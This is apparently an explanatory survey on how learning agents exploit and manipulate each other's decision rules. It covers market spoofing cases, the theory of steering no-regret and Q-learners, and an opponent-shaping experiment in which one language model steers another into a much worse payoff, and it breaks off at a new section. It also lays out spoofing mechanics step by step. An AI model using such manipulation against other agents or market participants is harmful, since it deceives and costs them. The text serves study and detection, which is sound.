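# Manipulation among learning agents: how agents exploit each other's decision rules, and how this can be detected and penalised

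## What it means to exploit another agent's decision rule

Programs that trade, set prices, bid or negotiate increasingly learn their behaviour from data. Such a program reacts to what others do, and if its reactions are predictable, another agent can profit by provoking them. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers study when this is possible, and financial regulators have begun to ask how to detect it and respond.

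The stock market supplies a simple example. A market maker is a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose a market maker's program offers to buy at 99 and to sell at 100, and raises both prices by 1 after every purchase, however small. A trader who has noticed this buys 1,000 shares at 100, then ten at 101, ten at 102 and ten at 103. The program now offers to buy at 103, and if it will take that many, the trader sells it all 1,030 shares at that price. The shares cost 103,060 and sell for 106,090, so the trader gains 3,030 at the market maker's expense. These numbers are invented, but *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), concerns two day traders who used this pattern against a real program.

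The program's *decision rule* is the mapping from what it observes (a purchase) to what it does (raise both prices). A programmer wrote this rule by hand, whereas a *learned agent* is a program that gets its decision rule from training on data or reward. Its *learning rule* is the procedure by which it changes the decision rule after seeing results. The trader is the *manipulator* and the program is the *target*, though a learned agent could fill either role. *Exploitation* means choosing actions because of how another agent will predictably respond, and gaining at that agent's expense. *Manipulation* is exploitation that works by feeding the other agent misleading signals or distorting what it learns. Buying the thirty extra shares is manipulation because the purchase looks like demand to the program, but the trader has no use for the shares except to move the price.

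### Responding to a fixed rule and steering a learning one

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts, and the surroundings return a new state and a numerical reward. The learning rule then uses the reward to adjust the agent's decision rule, called a policy. A policy can be a table or a neural network, and it generally gives each available action a probability. The goal is a high total reward over a whole run, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

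In multi-agent learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. From any one agent's perspective, the others are part of the environment. An agent's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most reward while the others' policies stay fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) writes this as the policy φᵢ that maximises Jᵢ(φᵢ, φ₋ᵢ), where Jᵢ is agent i's expected total reward and φ₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies.

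An agent exploits another's fixed decision rule by playing the best response to it, in a situation where its gain is the other agent's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always throws rock is always to throw paper. Paper also exploits a weaker bias. If the player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always throwing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of a quarter of the stake per round.

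Once the rock player starts to learn, playing paper no longer wins reliably. As the other agents update their policies, the best action in the same observed state keeps changing, which Maisonhaute and colleagues call the moving target problem. Learning therefore gives an agent some protection against exploitation. A market-making program that adjusted its rule after losses might well stop raising its prices for ten-share purchases.

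But learning also makes a second form of exploitation possible. As *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* points out, an agent's actions become part of the data from which other agents learn. A manipulator can therefore choose its actions so that the target learns a worse decision rule. Choosing actions to influence what another agent learns is called *opponent shaping*.

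*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with two copies of a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The copies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. When each copy updated its policy after every 20 rounds and treated the other as part of its environment, both learned to defect and scored 1.00 a round. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. It saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five 20-round blocks, to maximise its total over all five. Its reward therefore included the effects of its own play on four or more of its partner's updates. The shaper ended up scoring 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10. The partner could have scored at least 1.00 by always defecting,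 so it had learned a worse rule than it would have without the shaper's influence.

The shaper did this by cutting its cooperation sharply at first, holding it for a while at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrawing most of what was left. Extra information alone did not produce the effect, since an agent that saw a summary of past play but trained in the ordinary way failed to achieve it. Steering can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, where both gain from coordinating, the same method raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to about 3.96. The experiment used one small model and games with two moves, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible but provides little evidence of how easily it would work elsewhere.

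### Why a learner can arrive at this unprompted

An agent can learn to manipulate others without being instructed to. A learning rule reinforces whatever tends to precede reward, whether or not the reward comes from another agent's mistake. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, makes this argument about trading. A program set up to sell may learn that placing buy orders first prompts others to buy and gets it a better price. The program does not take into account whether the orders mislead anyone; in AFM's words, "it merely learns that it works." AFM offers this as an illustration of trial-and-error learning, not as a case it has observed.

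Such exploits can be hard to discover. In the market-maker example, each of the three small purchases is made at a worse price than the last, so a learner that judged every trade by its immediate profit would drop them. Only a learner whose reward includes the proceeds of the final sale can learn that the purchases are worthwhile. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that longer planning horizons give more opportunities for manipulation, and that the incentive depends on how easily the system can influence its target. The learner must also happen to try the right sequence during training, which becomes less likely as the sequence gets longer.

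Some models supply the manipulative tactic instead of having the agent discover it. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a trader as a reward-maximising agent moving across a grid of investment levels, where a blocked cell stands for a contract too thinly traded to buy. The agent can buy and sell honestly, or it can choose a "manipulative buy" that moves the block out of its way. Such a model can show when a trader who already has the tactic gains by using it, but not that a learner would assemble the tactic from ordinary orders, which is the more worrying possibility.

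### The order book and how spoofing works

The manipulative buy in that model represents *spoofing*, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. Spoofing works because of the information other traders look at.

Many exchanges run on a limit order book, which *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) defines as the record of all outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset, arranged by price. A limit order specifies a price and waits in the book, while a market order trades immediately at the best available price. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the depth at a given price is the volume waiting there. Orders with better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade oldest first. The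 owner of a waiting order can cancel it at any time.

Traders read the book because it helps them to guess the next price. If much more volume is waiting to sell than to buy, the price is more likely to fall. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, give a measure of this imbalance from earlier work:

I = Σ wₖBₖ / Σ wₖ(Bₖ + Sₖ)

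Here Bₖ and Sₖ are the volumes waiting to buy and to sell at the k-th best price on each side, and wₖ is the weight on that price. With equal weights, a value of one half means a balanced book and a lower value means pressure to sell.

A few trades in copper futures, which an American appeals court set out in the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), show spoofing at work:

1. Coscia's program placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price of the moment.
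2. It placed large buy orders at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. Demand seemed to be building, the price rose, and the five contracts sold at 32,755.
3. The program then reversed. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32,750, and orders to sell 184 contracts at 32,770 and then 32,765.
4. Supply now seemed abundant, the price dropped, and the program bought its five contracts at 32,750 and cancelled the large orders.

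The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. The program repeated it tens of thousands of times. Its programmer testified that he understood the aim was to "get a reaction from the other algorithms."

Suppose 100 contracts are waiting on each side of the book, so that I is 0.50. The 184 decoy contracts lower I to 100/384, or 0.26, and the five contracts that Coscia actually wanted to buy raise it only to 0.27. A program that sells when I falls will then sell, following a rule that is sensible in a market without decoys.

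Decoys carry some risk because anyone can trade against them while they stand, and a large order at the best price may well be executed. Fabre and Challet explain that spoofers therefore tend to place decoys deeper in the book, trading off influence on the price against the chance of execution. They cite an earlier estimate in which the weights wₖ did not shrink with distance from the best price, so a decoy some way off may lose little influence. Coscia's program also limited the risk by withdrawing the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, or as soon as any part of them traded.

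Spoofing harms traders who rely on the order book. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market with 500 agents that bid at random around a private valuation, 500 that trade on the gap between the price and their own valuation, and ten that predict short-term price moves from the order book. Spoofing harmed these ten, and larger decoy orders harmed them more, up to a limit. They could have avoided the harm by ignoring the order book, but they would have lost the information they trade on.

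### Skill, manipulation, deception and collusion

Much exploitation is ordinary skill. A chess player who prepares for an opponent's favourite opening is exploiting a decision rule, and no one minds. Similarly, in markets, a pension fund building a large holding may buy steadily, and a learned agent that recognises this pattern may buy ahead of the fund and push up the price it pays. AFM distinguishes this from traditional front-running because it uses no inside information. It also involves no false signal, so on the definitions above it is exploitation without manipulation. AFM still worries that programs that do it persistently could drive large investors away from public markets.

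Bluffing is a harder case because a bluff is a misleading signal, but one that the other side has agreed to expect. Poker players know that a large bet may be a bluff, and they play accordingly. Markets tolerate some concealment on similar grounds. Norges Høyesterett mentions the investor who splits a big purchase into small orders to hide the real demand, which misleads others but which nobody thinks of punishing. The line between this and spoofing is partly a matter of convention. Much of the reason they are treated differently seems to be that a split order understates real interest, while a spoofer's decoy order displays interest that doesn't exist. A learner is unlikely to pick up this distinction from profits alone.

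Deception is narrower than manipulation. On the account that Carroll and colleagues adopt, a deceiver intends to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, but manipulation does not require this. Their example is a person who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you, truthfully, about recent crashes. Deception is hard to apply to programs because it is unclear whether a quoting rule has beliefs. The concept of a misleading signal is easier to apply. The target's rule relies on the fact that people who buy a share normally want to own it, and the manipulator buys without wanting to own it.

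Exploitation harms one of the agents, whereas collusion harms a third party. AFM describes how pricing programs may learn that every price cut provokes a matching cut, stop cutting, and settle at high prices without any agreement. Each program gains from the other's high prices, and customers pay more. Exploitation and collusion can overlap, for instance when one seller trains another to keep its prices high and then takes most of the profit.

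### Four proposed criteria

Carroll and colleagues, writing about AI systems that manipulate people, found that existing notions of manipulation involve incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four can also be applied when the target is a program, with varying success.

An *incentive* exists if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. One can test for it by checking whether a diagram of causes and effects contains a path from the agent's actions to its reward through the target's behaviour. The opening example has such a path, because small purchases raise the program's quote, and the quote sets the price of the final sale. Someone who knows the training set-up and the target's rule can identify the incentive without watching the agent, but this does not show whether the agent acts on it.

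*Intent* is meant to settle that. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which implies nothing about consciousness or blame. A definition without intent would cover too much, since a learner trying actions at random will sometimes place and cancel an order that happens to move the price. But including intent requires a way to measure it, and there is no consensus on one. Some definitions depend on what the agent foresees, which an outsider can rarely know. Another proposal they discuss depends on whether the agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. An experimenter could test this by making the market maker's quote stop responding to small purchases, letting the agent go on learning, and seeing whether the small purchases stop. The question matters in practice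 because American law requires intent for market manipulation and British law does not.

*Covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them, transfers worst to learning agents, because a quoting program is not aware of anything. Its owner might be aware, but the small purchases in the opening example are visible to the whole market. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation of people, but warns that even there, relying on it can backfire.

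*Harm* transfers best from people to learning agents. Carroll and colleagues argue that any line between harmful and harmless influence on people involves contested values, whereas harm to a trading program can be measured in lost profit. Measuring it still requires choosing a baseline, because harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. *Learning Not to Spoof* ran the same market with the spoofing agent in an "honest" mode that left out the decoy orders. This is a better baseline than removing the agent, because even an honest competitor costs its rivals some profit.

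From behaviour alone, an investigator can identify harm fairly well if there is a baseline for comparison, and can infer intent to some extent by changing the situation and watching how the agent responds. Establishing incentive requires knowledge of the training and the market, and establishing covertness requires evidence from the target's side.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theoretical work can prove which learning rules can be exploited and how much an opponent can gain, measured by quantities such as regret and Stackelberg value, but the proofs hold only under their assumptions. Experiments in games and simulated markets test whether trained agents learn to exploit these rules, and experiments with language models test whether agents with broader abilities do so too. Court records show that the tactics have worked with real money at stake, though people devised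 them in the two cases above. Tests of audits and penalties measure what an outsider can detect or deter, and the law determines what a prosecutor would have to prove.

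## Theory: which learning rules can be exploited, and by how much

How well learning protects an agent from exploitation depends on what the agent keeps track of, and theorists have largely settled this question for simple repeated games.

These papers study a game that two agents play T times. In each round, both agents choose an action simultaneously, and a fixed table gives each agent's payoff. One agent, the learner, chooses its actions using a learning rule. The other, the manipulator (called the "optimizer" in most papers), knows the payoff table and something about how the learner learns, and can plan its whole sequence of actions in advance.

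### The benchmark and two kinds of regret

A manipulator can always pick one strategy, stick to it and wait for the learner to adapt. The *Stackelberg value* is the most it can earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy to which the learner best-responds. The strategy may be mixed, which means that it gives each action a fixed probability. In symbols,

V = max u_M(α, b), over all mixed strategies α and all b in BR(α)

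where u_M is the manipulator's average payoff and BR(α) is the set of the learner's best responses to α. If the learner is indifferent between two responses, the definition counts the one that the manipulator prefers.

A learner's regret measures how much better it could have done against the actions its opponent actually played. Write aₜ and bₜ for the manipulator's and the learner's actions in round t, and u_L for the learner's payoff. *Hindsight regret* compares the learner with its single best fixed action:

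R_hindsight = max over b of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, b) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)]

*Swap regret* lets the comparison replace each action separately. A swap function π might turn every Left into Right and leave everything else alone:

R_swap = max over π of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)]

Swap regret is never smaller than hindsight regret, because replacing every action with b is one of the allowed swaps. A learning rule has low regret of either kind if that regret grows more slowly than T whatever the opponent does, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

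Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a manipulator can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any learner with low hindsight regret, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The manipulator plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, with the probabilities adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so the learner can deviate in only a vanishing share of rounds. To earn more than the Stackelberg value, the manipulator has to change its play over time. Theorists call a learning rule *manipulable* if, in some game, doing so brings an extra gain that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

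### A learner that follows past totals

A learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far can be exploited, because an opponent who predicts its next action can make sure that action earns nothing. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, shows that every rule without randomness has this weakness. The usual solution is to choose actions at random, with higher probability for those that have done better. The exponential weights rule, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge, plays action b with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^U_b, where U_b is the total that b would have earned so far (on a scale where the highest payoff is 1) and ε sets the speed of learning. With a suitable ε, this rule has low hindsight regret.

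Exponential weights is a *mean-based* rule, meaning that it almost never plays an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. If action i trails action j by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the learner plays i with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many of the standard rules with low hindsight regret are mean-based, and Deng and colleagues built a game in which all mean-based rules can be exploited. In the version below, 0.1 replaces a small number that depends on γ in the original. Each cell gives the manipulator's payoff and then the learner's.

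| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if it always played Down, the learner would play Mid. Suppose the manipulator plays Up with a fixed probability p. The learner's average payoff is 1.1p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid, and 0 from Right. Below p = 0.5, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the manipulator −2 a round. Between 0.5 and about 0.91, it is Right, which gives the manipulator 2 − 4p, at most 0 in this range. Above 0.91, it is Left, which gives the manipulator 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

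The manipulator now plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The table shows the total that each of the learner's actions would have earned by a given round.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | keeps playing Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | the game ends |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds and then Right for about 450. The manipulator earns nothing while the learner plays Left and 2 a round while it plays Right, about 900 in all. An exponential weights learner would shift from Left to Right gradually rather than in a single round. This makes the manipulator's total somewhat smaller in a short game, but matters less the longer the game is.

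The learner's hindsight regret, the usual standard, is 0, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. Mid looked bad throughout because it would have lost 500 points in the first half, when the manipulator played Up to create that record without reducing its own payoff. This fits the definition of manipulation as distorting what the target learns.

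The trick depends on timing, because in the next few rounds Mid's total would move ahead and the manipulator would start losing 2 a round. Starting again would also lose it a lot. Left now trails Right by 450 and gains only 0.1 on Right for each round of Up, so it would need 4,500 rounds to catch up. During those rounds the learner would answer Up with Right, and the manipulator would again lose 2 a round. A manipulator with 10,000 rounds to play would do better to plan one long cycle, with 5,000 rounds of each action, and earn about 9,000.

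Deng and colleagues generalise this into a steering problem. A mean-based learner's next action depends only on the differences between its actions' total payoffs, so a manipulator can treat those differences as a position on a map. The map is divided into regions according to which action has the highest total, and each of the manipulator's actions moves the learner in a known direction. The best manipulation is the path that gives the manipulator the highest average payoff, and the same path works against every mean-based learner.

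### Why low swap regret protects the learner

A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it has used. Hartline explains that when the learner in the example moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. The manipulator plays Down in all of those rounds, so Mid beats Right in the new record from the start. The earlier losses don't count in this record, and the learner soon moves to Mid.

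The general theorem is that a manipulator facing a learner with low swap regret can earn no more than V·T plus an amount that grows more slowly than T. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Let α be the manipulator's mixture of actions over all the rounds in which the learner played b. If some other response to α were clearly better than b, the learner would have gained by swapping b for it in those rounds, and its swap regret would be high. So b is nearly a best response to α. V is by definition the most the manipulator can get per round from any mixture to which the learner best-responds, so it gets no more than about V per round from this group of rounds, or from any other.

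Hartline's version of the proof also covers learners with some swap regret. If the average swap regret is r per round, the manipulator earns at most V + C·r per round, where C is a constant that depends on the game. In the example, C is 2, so with a swap regret of 0.45 per round the manipulator can earn at most 0.90 per round, which is exactly what it earned.

A learner can achieve low swap regret in practice. Hartline describes a standard construction that runs one copy of an ordinary learning rule, such as exponential weights, for each action. In every round, each copy recommends a mixture of actions, and the learner picks one copy at random to follow. It sets the probabilities so that the chance of following the copy for action a equals the overall chance of playing a. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability that the learner followed it. The copy for Right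 therefore learns mainly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play Right.

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learning rule suffers swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a manipulator earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value. In their game, the learner's payoffs reproduce that sequence, and the manipulator's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained by swapping actions. Replaying the sequence therefore earns the manipulator R/2, while a fixed strategy earns nothing because a learner that best-responds has nothing to gain by swapping. The three-action game has a similar structure, since the manipulator's payoff when the learner plays Right is always twice what the learner would gain by moving to Mid.

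This shows that a learner without low swap regret can be exploited in some game, though that game may be nothing like the one it plays. In two kinds of game, the weaker guarantee is enough to prevent exploitation.

If the learner has only two actions, Left and Right, low hindsight regret implies low swap regret. Replacing every Left with Right gains as much as playing Right throughout, so hindsight regret already bounds the gain from each one-way swap. Exchanging the two actions gains the sum of what the two one-way swaps gain, so that gain is also small.

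In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, low hindsight regret also limits how much a manipulator can gain. Anything it earns above the value of the game comes out of the learner's payoff and so appears as regret. The manipulator can still earn a little extra while the learner adapts. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) distinguishes the surplus earned while the learner is still abandoning bad actions from the surplus earned because it reacts late to changes in play. For a learner with step size η, the first grows roughly like 1/η and the second like ηT, where T is the number of rounds. If η is set to 1/√T, both grow like √T and become negligible per round.

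A learner can still be exploited if it forgets old results, even in the formal sense of having low hindsight regret on every stretch of rounds and not just over the whole game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives a game with three actions on each side and a learner that gradually moves its probabilities towards whichever action is currently doing best. The learner's regret is low on every interval, but a manipulator that switches actions each time the learner has settled on one still earns about T/2, against a Stackelberg total of T/3.

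### Buyers, budgets and several learners at once

These results assume that both players' payoffs depend only on their actions. In an auction, the payoffs also depend on how much the buyer wants the item, which the seller does not know. Theorists call games with such private information Bayesian.

The study of manipulable learners began with such a case. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a mean-based buyer. Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and the buyer values the item at 1/2 in half of them and at 1/4 in the rest. A fixed price of either 1/4 or 1/2 brings in 300. The seller can earn more by allowing only bids of 0 or 1. For the first 600 rounds, a bid of 1 wins the item for free, and after that it wins the item at the full price of 1. By round 600, bidding 1 has an excellent record. In later rounds when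 the buyer values the item at 1/2, it loses 1/2 on each purchase, but it keeps buying because the record stays positive until the very end. When it values the item at 1/4, it loses 3/4 on each purchase and stops after about 200 more rounds. The seller collects about 400 out of a total value of 450, and the buyer ends with no net gain.

Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract nearly the whole value of the items, whatever the distribution of the buyer's valuations, by adding more bid options and timing when each one is good or bad for the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several buyers at once. The seller needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based, not which algorithm each one uses. The scheme requires buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them, so a ban on overbidding would block it, although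 the seller may still profit in other ways.

In Bayesian games, a learner that runs a separate low-swap-regret rule for each possible valuation can still be exploited. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which a manipulator facing such a learner beats the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. They proposed a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which treats a complete plan ("bid high if the value is high, otherwise bid low") as a single action that can be swapped for another plan. Keeping polytope swap regret low is enough to protect the learner. They could not prove that this is necessary, only that a weaker condition, low linear swap regret, is. Fikioris and colleagues credit later work with an exact condition, based on profile swap regret. Hartline notes that ordinary swap regret is also not enough in games with several moves in sequence, such as poker. Protection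 can also require a lot of computation, because the method that Mansour and colleagues describe has to handle every plan, and ten possible valuations and three actions already give 59,049 plans.

No learning rule can guarantee low regret of either kind to an advertiser with a fixed budget, because the advertiser has to decide whether to buy now or save without knowing what is coming. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless constructed a learner that a manipulator cannot exploit. It forecasts what each of its actions will earn and cost, chooses the best affordable response, and keeps its forecasts accurate on average for each response separately. A manipulator then earns at most the budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, plus an amount that grows like √T. They also found that protection from manipulation comes with good earnings when there are no budgets, but that a learner with a budget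 can be impossible to manipulate and still do badly against an opponent that isn't trying to manipulate it. This happens when errors in its forecasts cancel out and it never discovers an action that it could afford. Their algorithm uses a second check on its forecasts to prevent this.

Many real advertising platforms use a much simpler rule that scales all of an advertiser's bids by one number, lowering it after overspending and raising it after underspending. In theory, such a rule would be exploitable in general, but it can be safe in the market where people use it. According to Fikioris and colleagues, their earlier work showed that the simplest controller of this kind is safe from manipulation in second-price auctions (where the winner pays the second-highest bid), under a mild assumption about how valuations vary.

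Several learners facing one manipulator are harder to protect than a single learner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) describe an online marketplace whose owner can watch every seller's pricing algorithm and adjust the rules to extract as much as possible. Even if each seller uses a rule with low swap regret, the owner may still gain by manipulating them as a group. They constructed algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers adopt them, but each round requires computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method exists for games in general. Sellers could avoid this difficulty by sharing secret random numbers, which would let them act as one player, but they may not trust each other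 enough, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

### Controlling a Q-learner

Many learning agents, including those in much of the research on pricing algorithms, use Q-learning instead of a rule with a regret guarantee. In its simplest form, the agent keeps an estimate q(b) of the payoff from each action b. After playing b and receiving payoff u, it updates q(b) to q(b) + α(u − q(b)), where α is a step size. It plays actions with higher estimates more often.

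*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) treats the learner's estimates as a system that the manipulator controls. A manipulator that knows the payoffs and the update rule, and sees every action, can compute these estimates exactly. It can then round them to a grid and use standard planning methods to find the best action for each possible set of rounded estimates.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary Q-learners ended up cooperating about 95% of the time. When a manipulator replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the manipulator defected while getting its partner to cooperate. The manipulator's payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205. In a zero-sum game with four actions each, its payoff rose from 0.447 to 0.534. The manipulator made these gains without the long build-up of the three-action game. With the step size of 0.05 used here, a Q-learner's estimate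 of an action's value mostly reflects the last few dozen times it played that action, and the manipulator discounted the future so steeply that it looked only a handful of rounds ahead. A short memory thus gives a manipulator less history to build up, but also lets it change the learner's estimates quickly.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

In all these cases the manipulator plays the game itself. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, instead consider users whose software plays for them. Each user tells a learning agent their costs or valuations, and the agents then play each other repeatedly. Each agent keeps its hindsight regret low, measured by the costs or valuations its user reported. A user can gain by lying to their own agent, even though it is trying to help, because the agent takes the other side's behaviour as given while the user can foresee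 how the other side's agent will react.

In the main example, two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both users report this cost truthfully, each agent learns to produce 1/6, the price settles at 2/3, and each firm makes a profit of 1/36, or about 0.028. If one user instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent raises output to 1/4 and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The price drops to 5/8, but the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32, about 0.031, while its rival's falls to 1/64, about 0.016.

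If both users misreport optimally, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, less than it would if both were honest. The users are in a prisoner's dilemma, although customers benefit from a lower price.

Better learning rules would not stop this. A profit of 1/32 is the Stackelberg value, which the first firm would earn by announcing its output and letting the other respond. Low swap regret prevents an opponent from earning more than that value, but agents with truthful users would have settled at the Nash equilibrium, which pays less. The user's lie makes its agent commit to an output instead. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that if one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and the Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium, that player gains by misreporting to its own agent, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. They also report that users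 of such agents have a reason to misreport in second-price auctions, which economists value because honest bidding is optimal, but prefer to tell the truth in first-price auctions.

### When it pays to be exploitable

The theorems limit what a manipulator earns, and those earnings need not come at the learner's expense. In one experiment by Arslantas and colleagues, a strategic player steered two Q-learners whose aims it shared, and the average payoff of all three rose from 0.159 to 0.240. When its aims opposed theirs, the Q-learners' payoff fell from 0.147 to 0.081.

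Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, cite similar findings for contracts, where one party pays another for results and both can do better if the learner uses a manipulable rule. They therefore ask which rules are worth choosing when the learner does not know the opponent's payoffs. One rule dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent and much better against at least one.

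A learning rule can be described by its menu, the set of long-run average outcomes that an opponent can bring about by playing against it. All rules with low swap regret have the same menu, even though some of them work quite differently. That menu lies inside the menu of every rule with low hindsight regret. A learner that switches from exponential weights to a rule with low swap regret therefore reduces the set of outcomes its opponent can bring about. Some of the removed outcomes would have hurt the learner, but others might have suited both sides.

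No rule dominates one with low swap regret. In some games other rules do dominate exponential weights, so using it there is a mistake. But the better rule often does not have low swap regret, and can instead have a larger menu, to which the learner has added outcomes that both sides might want. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers a learner that has a list of the payoffs its opponent might have, with a probability for each. It shows how to quickly compute the best rule that still has low hindsight regret. In effect, this rule offers each type of opponent a particular outcome, and falls back on low swap regret if the opponent departs from it. Finding such a rule seems a more sensible aim than making manipulation impossible, at least for a learner with some idea of whom it is facing.

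### What the manipulator has to know

How much of a threat these results pose depends on whether a real manipulator could meet their conditions. The manipulator must know the learner's payoffs, which is often a demanding requirement. It does not need to know the learning rule in detail, because the Stackelberg floor holds against any rule with low hindsight regret, and the strategy in the three-action game works against any mean-based rule.

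Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied a manipulator that knows only its own payoffs. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the manipulator uses, some learner with low hindsight regret holds it below the Stackelberg value in one of these games. The manipulator cannot always find out which game it is in, because a learner may hide its payoffs while still keeping its regret low. A manipulator that doesn't know the learner's payoffs is therefore not guaranteed even the Stackelberg value.

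That learner is built to frustrate its opponent, however, and ordinary learning rules reveal much more about the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues show that a manipulator can estimate these payoffs accurately enough to choose a near-Stackelberg strategy if the learner has two actions and improves its payoff at each step, or if it uses a common gradient method with known step sizes. The manipulator experiments for a vanishing share of the rounds, then commits to a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg strategy, which brings its payoff back to the Stackelberg value. The result does not show that an uninformed manipulator can exceed that value, as the manipulator in the three-action game did.

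Full knowledge does not make the best manipulation easy to find either. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence's against mean-based learners in every game. The proof encodes a hard problem about networks as a game in which the manipulator must first prepare the learner's actions and then profit from them, and some preparations interfere with others. The result concerns the worst case in large games. It does not protect a learner in a game like the one above, where the winning plan is to play Up and then Down.

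The guarantees for learners also take many rounds to become effective. In the three-action game, Hartline's best bound for the construction with one copy per action limits swap regret to about 0.23 a round over 1,000 rounds. That still allows the manipulator up to 0.46 a round, half of what it took from the learner that followed past totals. Over a million rounds, the limit on the manipulator's gain falls to about 0.015. This limit falls far more slowly in other games. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner prefers Right to Left by a small amount ε, and the manipulator gains 1 whenever the learner plays Left. If ε is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.01 a round lets the manipulator earn 1 a round, against a Stackelberg value of 0.

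Finally, the core theorems concern one game with the same payoffs in every round, where only the learner's memory carries over. In a market, a trader's holdings also carry over, so thirty small purchases can raise the value of a thousand shares bought earlier. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a market maker with low hindsight regret is safe, even though a trade between two parties is zero-sum in money. They also assume that the manipulator plans. An agent that had to discover the strategy in the three-action game by trial and error would play 550 rounds without a reward before receiving its first.

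## Experiments in games: agents trained to beat or steer other agents

Trained agents find exploits by trial and error in games far too large to solve exactly. They need a lot of practice against the same opponent, and in most experiments the researchers provide that practice.

### Training an attacker against a frozen target

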